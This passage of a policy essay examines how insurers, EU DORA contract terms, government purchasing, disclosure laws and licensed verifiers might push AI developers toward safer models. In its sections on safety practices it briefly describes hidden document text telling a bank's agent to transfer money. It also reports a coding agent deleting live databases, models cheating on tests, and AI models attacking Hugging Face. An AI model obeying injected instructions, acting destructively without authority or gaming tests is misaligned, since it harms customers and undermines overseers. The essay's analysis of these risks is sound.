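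Insurers paid only a small share of the cost. Trout cites estimates that they lost $400 million to $1.5 billion, and puts the worldwide cost at tens of billions. If the total was $20 billion, insurers paid between 2% and 7.5% of it, so they had much less reason than CrowdStrike's customers to press for better updates. They would also have struggled to recover their money from CrowdStrike, whose lawyers said its contract with Delta capped its liability at less than $10 million.

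Trout found no substantial increase in premiums in early reports either, and takes this as a sign that insurers had already allowed for such an event. By the last quarter of 2025, cyber insurance prices were falling by 7% worldwide, according to Marsh figures reported by Trinity Cyber. Insurers may have revised their worst-case estimates or tightened some policies privately. But there is no public sign that they made CrowdStrike's customers demand anything from the company, and insurers cutting prices to win business are in a weak position to start doing so.

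Insurers may even have made the outage slightly worse. CrowdStrike is a leading seller of endpoint detection, one of the two precautions that Trout says insurers now agree to require. The requirement probably prevents many attacks, but it also gives companies a reason to install software that has deep access to their computers and comes from a small group of suppliers. An AI insurer that required every customer to use the same approved model or safety filter would create a similar risk.

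### How AI models differ from firewalls

An AI insurer can learn about a product much sooner than At-Bay could. At-Bay based its first email ranking on four years of claims, and most of today's AI models will be out of use in four years. But an insurer can put thousands of questions to a new model on the day of its release, for about the $5,000 that Gallagher Re reported. An hour of testing will reveal whether a model often invents answers, whereas a firewall may pass every ordinary test and still have an undiscovered flaw.

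On the other hand, cyber insurers can find out which customers use a risky product more easily than AI insurers can. Coalition can search the internet for a customer's Cisco login page, but an outsider usually can't tell which model a bank's chatbot runs on. The AI insurer has to ask the bank, and the bank may have to ask its vendor. The insurer would also have to ask again whenever the model changes, or it would have the same problem with outdated questionnaires that Schwarcz and Wolff describe.

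Responsibility for fixing flaws is clearer with AI. At-Bay's customers took about ten weeks on average to install fixes for serious flaws, so a firewall maker could often blame the customer. A frontier developer usually runs the model itself and can fix it for everyone at once. It can't blame the bank for not installing the new version, although it can still blame the vendor's instructions or the bank's documents. But a bad update can also reach every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

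Attackers also matter less for some AI losses. A model can give wrong mortgage advice without being attacked, so a test of that behaviour should stay useful until the model changes. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that accidents are easier to predict than attacks in theory, but expect rapid changes in AI to cancel most of the advantage. Their objection is fair if insurers rely on old insurance claims, but weaker if they repeat a cheap test whenever a new model comes out.

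Better tests wouldn't by themselves make insurers press developers, though. At-Bay and Coalition had strong evidence about particular products, and they still mostly told customers to install patches, buy monitoring or switch products. AI insurers can also choose between pressing developers and advising customers, and some have a similar commercial interest in advising customers. AIUC, for example, earns its certification fee whether or not the developer improves the model.

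## Can regulated firms and governments obtain more?

A bank that dislikes its insurer's conditions can look for another insurer, but it has to follow the law. If the law lets banks buy an important service only under a contract with certain terms, a supplier that refuses those terms can't sell that service to any bank the law covers. The EU has had such a law for banks' contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. Governments also buy AI, and some are large enough to set their own terms.

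### What European banks must have in their contracts

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their computer systems fail or come under attack. Most of its duties fall on the financial firm, which stays fully responsible for whatever it buys. But the firm can comply only if its suppliers agree to the contract terms DORA requires.

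Every contract for computing services must require the supplier to state where it will process data, cooperate with the bank's regulators, and help if something goes wrong with its service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The contract must also let the bank leave if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, or if a material change could affect how well the service works.

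The terms are much stronger when the service supports a "critical or important function", which roughly means one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. They go well beyond what developers offer in their standard contracts:

| | Developers' standard terms | DORA's terms for important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Security reports | Access, inspection and audit by the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator |
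| Performance | No warranty of accuracy | Precise targets, and prompt correction when the supplier misses them |
| Notice | Little about faults | Reports of anything that might materially affect the supplier's ability to meet the targets |
| Leaving | At best, 12 months' notice before a service ends | A transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running |

DORA calls the audit rights "unrestricted", but the two sides can agree on other checks if an audit would affect the supplier's other customers. According to the European Commission, banks may also rely on outside certificates and pooled audits where appropriate. A developer could therefore satisfy many banks with one shared audit, which would be far cheaper than separate inspections.

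Whether the bank in the earlier examples gets these stronger terms depends on what its agent does. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours probably doesn't support an important function, while one that changes people's mortgage payments might. Vendors would often prefer the weaker terms. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code, and its *DORA Addendum* has customers acknowledge that the service doesn't directly support any critical or important function. That is plausible for a coding tool, but the bank must make its own assessment and answer to its regulator for it.

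DORA also requires a bank to consider, before signing, whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service. EU rules from 2025 add that when a subcontractor supports an important function, the vendor must obtain from it the same audit rights that the vendor gives the bank. An insurer would need this kind of flow-down term to reach a model developer.

### Did the suppliers agree?

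The large cloud companies have offered contract terms to meet DORA's requirements. Microsoft has a standard DORA addendum for eligible financial customers and a document that matches its contracts to each requirement. The addendum lets a customer leave if it objects to a material change involving one of Microsoft's important subcontractors. Smaller AI companies have followed. *DORA Addendum*, from the translation company DeepL, is meant to meet the same requirements in combination with the company's main agreement.

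Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to advertise a DORA addendum, though either may offer one privately to banks that ask. OpenAI's page for financial firms advertises data protection, access controls and activity logs that a bank can export for its own audits, but it doesn't mention DORA. A European bank could also buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose addendum might then cover the service. But a right to inspect Microsoft's data centres wouldn't tell the bank much about how OpenAI tests its models.

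Microsoft's addendum is good evidence that a supplier with a lot of market power will accept demanding terms when a whole industry has to ask for them. DORA wasn't the only reason Microsoft agreed, though, since it also has a separate agreement for financial customers and was used to giving them special treatment. Insurers can't make a whole industry ask for a term, because a customer can accept a contract without it and find a less strict insurer.

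Suppliers may still try to charge banks for the terms. Someone asked the EU's financial regulators whether a supplier may charge a bank just for signing a DORA addendum. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, lists the question as rejected.

### Direct supervision of developers

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list yet, and the officials gave no timetable.

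Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Suppliers can apply for designation, and a developer might do so because official supervision could make it easier to sell to cautious banks.

The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, including changes to how a supplier releases updates. After the CrowdStrike outage, an insurer worried about correlated losses would want someone to check how updates are released. The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information, but not merely for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can then tell banks to stop using the service, so even here the strongest threat to the supplier is losing its customers.

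This may not work as well on American companies as the law suggests. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. Regulators still have a growing reason to try. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes European Central Bank research which found that firms relying on the same few AI providers could face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks.

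### What insurers could do with it

DORA requires every financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for computing services and to note which ones support important functions. This register may be the most useful thing DORA produces for an insurer, which could ask for the relevant part before renewing a policy. If an insurer covered 200 banks and found that 120 depended on one developer for important services, it would know far more about its correlated risk than it could learn from a questionnaire about "use of AI".

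Audit results would be harder to get. The bank may choose an outside auditor, but its contract could stop it from showing the report to an insurer. DORA also covers insurers, so an insurer that relies on a model for an important function needs its own audit rights. That insurer would have to check whether it could use what it learned about the developer to price other companies' policies.

The audits would also focus on whether a service is secure and available. The law mentions quality, and a bank could in principle agree a target for the share of wrong answers. But a typical target is that the service is available 99.9% of the time, and a model can meet that target while giving bad mortgage advice.

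*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board, recommends that financial firms reassess an important AI system after any change to the model version, its safety settings or its provider. A bank can do this only if somebody tells it about the change. DORA requires a report if the change might materially affect the agreed service, so the bank and its insurer should make sure the contract counts a new model version as such a change.

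### The US government as a customer

American federal agencies must also follow rules for AI contracts. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to include terms that protect government data and make it easier to change suppliers. In December 2025 it added rules for large language models to carry out President Trump's order against what his administration calls "woke AI". Those rules require suppliers to provide basic documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers.

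The order also says that models should be truthful, politically neutral and open about uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. Openness about uncertainty is close to what Artificial Analysis measures with its guessing rate, and an insurer of the mortgage agent would want it too. But the government didn't set a required score, so a developer can presumably sell to agencies whether its model guesses on 4% or 59% of the questions it can't answer correctly.

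The most public test of the government's buying power began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

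| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
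| August | A federal judge in California finds a parallel designation unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the March designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The dates up to March come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts could reach opposite results because they considered different legal grounds. The California judge called the designation at issue there "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In Washington, the majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can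 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The full court had not ruled on Anthropic's request for a rehearing when the latest detailed account appeared on 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

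So far the Pentagon has been able to stop using Claude but hasn't made Anthropic accept its terms. Part of the reason is that the contract was small for Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February.

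The designation affected Anthropic partly through its customers, as an insurer's refusal would. Defence contractors that want to keep their Pentagon work have to use something other than Claude for it. But a 2018 law on the security of government suppliers allowed the Pentagon to do this, and insurers have no such power.

The dispute also gives reason to doubt that large buyers will make models safer, since the Pentagon pressed for permission to use them in more ways. If an insurer asked a defence contractor to use only models with strict limits on military use, the contractor might have to choose between its insurance and its main customer, and would almost certainly choose the customer.

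### What disclosure laws tell an underwriter

The EU and several American states require developers to disclose information whether or not a customer asks. The EU's AI Act has required documentation from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, including the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer allows, and the type and origin of the training data.

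The bank's vendor is entitled to this documentation. The insurer isn't, but its underwriter could ask the vendor for a copy and check whether the bank's agent stays within the uses the developer allows. The underwriter would be less likely to learn how often the model gives wrong answers, because detailed test results for the most powerful models go to the EU's AI Office.

For high-risk uses, such as judging creditworthiness, the Act also requires a written agreement in which the supplier of an AI component promises the information and technical access that the maker of the finished system needs. Allen explains that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for standalone systems, and to August 2028 for systems inside products that other safety laws cover.

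California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are about catastrophes. Both apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | In force | What the developer must disclose | What an underwriter could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Allowed uses and known limitations |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; serious incidents to the state within 15 days | How the developer says it tests for catastrophic risks, and who decides on release |
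| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A public safety framework; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

None of this will help insurers much in pricing cover for the mortgage agent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An error that gave ten thousand customers slightly wrong repayment dates would fall far below both thresholds. Incident reports go to state officials, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, so an insurer couldn't use them to warn its customers about a particular model.

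Underwriters who sell directors and officers (D&O) insurance to the developers themselves have the most to gain. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer promised a certain test in its framework and then skipped it, investors could also sue its directors. A D&O underwriter therefore has good reason to read the framework and ask for evidence that the company follows it. This route to a frontier developer is more direct than any that starts with the bank, but it covers only what the developer has chosen to promise.

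New York gave oversight of developers to its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The department could become unusually well informed about both industries, but the RAISE Act doesn't require it to share developers' incident reports with insurers. Illinois will go further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An underwriter could reasonably trust an outside auditor's report more than a framework the developer wrote about itself.

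### Should the law limit liability waivers?

A developer that pays at most one year's fees when its model causes a loss has limited reason to prevent losses larger than that. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones. It would also stop a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive the deployer's rights or unreasonably limit its own liability. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

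In the earlier example, a model's wrong answers cost a vendor $15 million and the contract capped its recovery at $2 million. Without the cap, the vendor's insurer could pay the claims and then pursue the developer for the full $15 million. It would still have to prove that the model was defective, which would be difficult if the vendor's instructions or the bank's documents had contributed to the mistake. But the developer would have a reason to prevent such losses even if no insurer ever asked it to. (The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim against the makers of faulty software components, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses like these.)

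The main objection is that nobody knows what to charge for the extra liability. Given the range of risks in the underwriting example, the developer would need to add between 0.25% and 12.5% to the bill of a customer that spends $2 million a year. A cautious developer would charge near the top of the range or refuse risky customers, and careful vendors would pay for careless ones. Businesses that understand the risk might do better to agree on a lower price and buy their own insurance.

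This objection is serious against unlimited liability but weaker against a higher cap. A law could, for instance, set a minimum cap of five years' fees. The vendor could then recover up to $10 million, and the developer would still know the most it could owe any one customer. Courts applying the bill's ban on "unreasonable" limits might reach a similar result, though they could take years to decide what is reasonable.

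Higher liability for developers could also make insurers less demanding. An insurer that expects to recover its payouts from OpenAI has less reason to care which model its customer uses, just as copyright indemnities give insurers less reason to ask how much a model copies. That would matter little if the developer already had a strong reason to fix the model.

### Licensed verification bodies

Allen's paper for the think tank CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations. These bodies would check AI systems against measurable standards, and their findings would have legal consequences. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the research.

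Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. Companies can volunteer their AI deployments for verification, and a court will give the result some weight if somebody sues. An Ohio bill would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked, unless there was intentional misconduct or the company misled the verifier. A bank could benefit from either scheme without its model's developer doing anything.

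The Great American AI Act, a draft that members of both parties in Congress released in June 2026, would apply directly to developers. Each large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year of the law's passage and undergo a check every six months. The verifier would see unredacted documents, judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and report any serious weakness. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, so it might replace the Illinois audits before they begin.

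If insurers could see the verifiers' reports, they would have an outside assessment of the developer, which AIUC-1 doesn't give them. Allen suggests that a state insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for verified deployments. Restoring cover would probably matter much more than lowering premiums, for the reasons given earlier.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and like Zeltser, he cites the credit-rating agencies. A verifier that failed too many models would lose business to a more lenient one. Allen replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public licence. He adds that the Connecticut and Ohio texts forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money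 at stake.

The reply is only partly convincing. Congress had already given the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise rating agencies in 2006, although this came late and the commission used it cautiously. A ban on owning shares doesn't address the fee, which was the main problem. With three large developers as potential clients, a verifier that lost one could lose a third of its income.

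A fairly simple way to deal with the fee is for a regulator to choose and pay the verifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Plants* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign verifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same way and charge the three companies for the fund. Insurers would then have much better reason to rely on the reports.

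## Which safety practices could this pressure change?

A bank's insurer pays if the bank's AI agent misleads a customer about her mortgage, but not if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack on a power grid, because the bank isn't responsible for that. So the insurer has a reason to care about the developer's efforts to stop the model from misleading customers, but almost none to care about its efforts to stop strangers from planning attacks with it.

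### Five things that can go wrong for a deployer

Some insurers have named the AI losses they will pay for. Munich Re covers hallucinations, bias, privacy breaches and harmful content (Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*), while Coalition covers AI-related security failures and some fraudulent payments. The table lists the problems a bank is most likely to have and practices that could prevent each one.

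| What goes wrong | What the developer could do | What the vendor or bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives false answers | Train the model to admit when it doesn't know | Check answers against approved documents |
| Customers' data leaks | Store less of the data, for less time | Let the agent see less data |
| Somebody hides malicious instructions in a document the agent reads | Train the model to ignore them | Filter documents; limit what the agent can do |
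| The agent does something nobody authorised | Train the model to stop and ask | Require approval for risky actions; keep backups |
| The model changes and old test results no longer apply | Give notice and keep the old version available | Retest often |

An insurer will usually prefer the remedies in the last column, so it has most reason to involve the developer where they work badly.

Notice of model changes is the best example of a safety practice that pressure from insurers could change. A vendor that tests its agent every three months could miss a harmful change in the underlying model for nearly that long. Developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which helps, but they eventually retire it. The developer always knows when it has changed a model, and can tell every customer at little expense.

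Resistance to malicious instructions is another good candidate. Suppose somebody sends the bank a document with hidden text that tells the agent to transfer money. The vendor can add a filter, but skilled attackers can usually get past it. The vendor can also stop the agent from making transfers, but then the bank may not want to buy the agent. A model that reliably ignored the hidden text would let the vendor sell a more useful agent and save the insurer money.

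Whether a model takes unauthorised actions matters more to an insurer when those actions can't be reversed. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted databases that PocketOS Software's live service depended on. A separate backup limits this kind of loss whichever model the agent uses, so an insurer would probably ask for backups before it asked about the model. But a backup can't recover money that an agent has sent to the wrong account.

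Some claims over chatbots are unrelated to how well the model works. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes Coalition's analysis of nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025, in which chatbots came up in 5% of the web privacy claims. The people suing relied on a 1969 Florida law and said the chatbot should have told them at the start that it was recording the conversation. A website owner can address that complaint by adding a sentence to the chatbot's greeting.

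### How many claims come from deployers?

Insurers will press for better models only if bad ones cost them money, and there are few public signs of that so far. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) tells insurance brokers that their clients who deploy AI "barely register in the data yet", based on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits.

The totals match those in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND published on 16 September 2026. They took the incidents and lawsuits from two public databases, and also read insurers' filings with state regulators. Hinton gives the main results:

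| Source | Generative AI cases | Largest group | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 713 incidents | 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Database of AI Litigation | 249 lawsuits | 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained models | 99 |

The mortgage customer's complaint would fall under "everything else" in both rows. Some of those 99 lawsuits are probably against developers too, like the ones over ChatGPT and suicide, so the number against companies like the bank may be much smaller.

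Neither database is a fair sample of what insurers pay. A fake video of a politician is more likely to make the news than a bank's quiet refund to a misled customer. Romanosky and Robinson also warn that nobody has fully confirmed the incidents. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with the opinions of American federal courts. It puts 261 incidents, or 26%, in a category for AI safety problems, failures and limitations, but finds no clear counterpart for that category in the opinions. The losses may have been too small to sue over, or the two sides may have settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

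A report from Gallagher Re, produced with MIT and the insurance start-up Testudo, seems to suggest the opposite. It counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that deployers carry most of the risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But the two counts may conflict less than they appear to. Patent and copyright claims made up 23.1% of Gallagher Re's cases, or about 160 if the total was 700, which is close to the 150 suits in RAND's largest group. The categories don't match exactly, but the counts may differ mainly in how many other kinds of lawsuit they include. Testudo sells insurance to deployers, so it benefits if they believe they carry most of the risk.

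Insurers suspect that they are missing AI-related claims. Allianz says confirmed AI losses are fairly low, but the head of its AI claims centre calls them "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Most insurers can't yet track AI's part in a claim, so they record the loss under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover. In a Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI (Insurance Business, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). Lawyers may be among the first deployers with a visible claims problem, since underwriters see losses rising as lawyers use more AI (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

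### What few claims do to the insurer's motive

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers and receives five AI claims a year, each for $1 million. If a safer model would prevent one claim in five, moving every deployer to it would save the insurer $1 million a year, or $100 per deployer. No deployer would change its model for a $100 discount. With 200 claims a year, the saving would be $4,000 per deployer, which might at least lead some of them to talk to their vendor.

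Claims also seem to be growing more slowly than the use of AI. Trout and colleagues find that lawsuits involving frontier AI have grown roughly threefold since 2023, while companies' spending on the leading models has grown 25-fold. Lawsuits per dollar spent have therefore fallen by about 88%. Lawsuits often come a year or more after the harm, so part of the gap may close. If it doesn't, premiums and any discounts on them will become even smaller relative to what deployers spend on models.

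Romanosky and Robinson think the largest group of insurers still neither covers nor excludes AI explicitly. Until those insurers label their AI claims, they can't tell which models caused those claims, so they have little reason to ask companies about the models they use.

Losses from one model can also fall on different insurers. A report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describes four scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms somebody else, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) explains that each involves different policies. If a better model saved four insurers $2.5 million each, none of them would spend more than that to bring about the improvement, while a single insurer that covered all four losses would spend up to $10 million.

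Deepfakes and misinformation make up most of the recorded incidents, but they give insurers little influence over developers. A company that pays a fraudster who imitated its director's voice may have a valid claim, so its insurer has a motive to reduce such frauds. The insurer can ask the company to confirm large payments by phone, but it can't ask it to switch to a safer model, because the company never chose the voice model and may not be able to find out which one the fraudster used.

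### Harm to buyers and harm to strangers

Trout thinks insurers have less to correct when accidents harm a product's buyers than when they harm other people, because buyers already punish careless companies. People who don't buy the product can sue the company but can't put pressure on it by switching to a competitor.

His framework starts with the gap between the care a company would ideally take and the care it takes without insurance. Insurance widens this gap through moral hazard, but the insurer's demands can narrow it. Insurance reduces harm overall only if those demands prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

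In an invented example, the ideal is for a developer to spend $10 million a year on preventing each of two kinds of accident:

| | Accident harms buyers | Accident harms strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending without insurance | $9 million | $3 million |
| After moral hazard | $7 million | $1 million |
| If the insurer's demands restore the ideal | $10 million | $10 million |
| Overall gain from insurance | $1 million | $7 million |

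A weak insurer could make things worse. If its demands added only $1.5 million in each case, the developer would spend half a million dollars less on both than it would without insurance.

Trout gives several reasons to think frontier developers spend too little on protecting strangers. They are racing for market share, and competitors can copy their safety research without paying for it. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each would like the others to pay for preventing it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, however much harm it has done.

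The losses that deployers' insurers pay for fall mostly on the bank and its customers, who are buyers in Trout's sense. If he is right, these insurers will press hardest for improvements that developers already have commercial reasons to make.

But commercial reasons haven't been enough to make every model reliable, since the models compared earlier differed enormously in how often they guessed or cheated. If buyers punished these faults severely, developers would struggle to sell the worst models. Trout's list of problems insurers might correct includes cases where the buyer knows less than the seller about a product's risks. That describes the bank well, so its insurer could still do some good by testing models and showing the bank the results.

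### Practices the bank's insurer has little reason to ask about

Three important safety practices mainly protect people who have no contract with the developer or the bank.

| Practice | What could happen without it | Effect on the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work | A thief copies them and runs the model without its safeguards | Probably none |
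| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The developer releases a model that can help somebody build a biological weapon | None |
| Taking care with internal use | An agent working for the developer damages its systems or attacks outsiders | Probably none |

An insurer could ask about these, and AIUC-1 calls for test results on weapons and cyberattacks. But better answers would save the bank's insurer almost nothing, so it has little reason to turn away a customer over a bad answer.

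Governments have a more direct interest. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on other companies. The state accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* (Novak Jones, 2026). *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) places the Hugging Face attack at the start of several months in which AI companies disclosed one alarming example after another.

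The victims' insurers might also have some influence. If a cyber insurer paid for the damage from an attack like this, it could try to recover the money from the developer, as car insurers are trying to do with Hyundai and Kia. The developer's liability cap wouldn't protect it against a victim that wasn't its customer. The risk of such a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to prevent attacks, but the insurer can sue only after the harm, and only if somebody can trace the attack to a particular model.

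### Safeguards that protect both groups

Some safeguards protect strangers as well as buyers, and for these the bank's insurer could be more useful than Trout's distinction suggests.

Insurers' pressure seems most likely to change how developers train agents not to exceed their instructions. A model that stops before deleting a company's database may also stop before breaking into somebody else's computer. If vendors chose models partly on tests of this behaviour, developers would have a commercial reason to improve it, and the improvement could carry over to the agents they use internally. But developers might instead train models to ask permission only in the situations that insurers test, as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crash-tested. To prevent this, insurers would need to vary their tests and include some in which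 the agent could harm someone outside the insured company.

Resistance to malicious instructions also protects outsiders, because an attacker who takes over the bank's agent could use it against other companies. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal with his own account can type his instructions directly, and the model is supposed to follow them. To stop him, the developer needs to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the bank's insurer has no stake in that.

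The overlap is smaller for security. Login checks and staff monitoring can protect both customers' data and the model's weights. But an audit of the systems that hold customers' data may not cover the computers that hold the weights. A government's spies may also put enough effort into stealing the weights to get past defences that would stop ordinary criminals. An insurer could ask for an audit that includes the weights, but the developer would have to pay for it, and it would save the insurer almost nothing.

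### Changing the contract instead of the model

A developer under pressure could also respond by changing its terms. Suppose banks complain that a model gives bad mortgage advice. The developer could forbid using the model for mortgages unless a person checks every answer. If a bank obeys, its customers are safer, though the model is no better. If the bank ignores the rule, its customers get the same bad advice, but the developer has a stronger defence in court and the bank's insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

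Some restrictions do reduce risk. A coding tool that can't delete a live database without a person's approval is safer than one that can, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. The tool enforces this limit, while a restriction written only in the contract relies on the customer to read it and comply. An insurer can tell which kind it has been offered by running the same test before and after the change. If the tool still deletes the database without approval, the restriction has changed who pays for the loss but hasn't prevented it.

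Trout points out that insurers that cover lawsuits may also find paying for lawyers a safer investment, sometimes, than paying for safety. He proposes that the law make clear who must pay, if possible without requiring the victim to prove negligence. He cites the American laws of the 1910s that made employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers weren't responsible for the whole fall, because machinery and working practices were improving anyway, but employers could no longer avoid the cost of injuries by blaming their workers.

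For AI, a rule like this would have to make the developer responsible for harm that only the developer can prevent. If the law made the bank pay for all the harm, the bank's insurer would inspect the bank rather than the developer.

### Insuring the developers directly

Because deployers' insurers have little reason to care about catastrophes, Trout would rather have developers insure each other. They would form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, and pay premiums based on how risky each company is and how much it does. The mutual could inspect its members and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Each developer would also have a reason to worry about its rivals' security, because it would help pay for their disasters.

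Trout doesn't expect this to happen without help, because large companies can insure themselves through captives and ordinary insurers are likely to exclude catastrophes once they think about them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout therefore suggests a narrow legal requirement for developers to hold cover for catastrophes, with a ban on using pure captives to meet it. If developers still didn't form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to provide the cover through a shared pool.

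A mutual would cover the right harms. If thieves stole a member's model and used it in an attack for which the member was liable, the mutual would have to pay, so it would want to know how well its members protect their weights. But the losses could be very large. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, which is about three quarters of the cash Anthropic reported having on hand.

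The main objection is that nobody knows how to price such a risk. Trout answers with the example of nuclear power, where insurers had very little data by the 1970s but estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. He says this was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years.

AI insurers would find it much harder than nuclear insurers to check their risk estimates. With 100 reactors running, a rate of one incident per 400 reactor-years means about one incident every four years. If three frontier developers each had the same yearly risk as a reactor, there would be one incident among them about every 133 years, and the models would have changed completely many times before then.

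Trout argues that even a crude premium would help, because a developer that did more risky work would pay more. This might slow the whole industry down a little. But if premiums were based only on size, a developer wouldn't pay less for guarding its weights or testing for dangerous capabilities. To reward those practices, the mutual would need inspectors whose findings affected what each member paid. The three developers that paid most of the premiums would also have most of the votes on how strict those inspectors should be.
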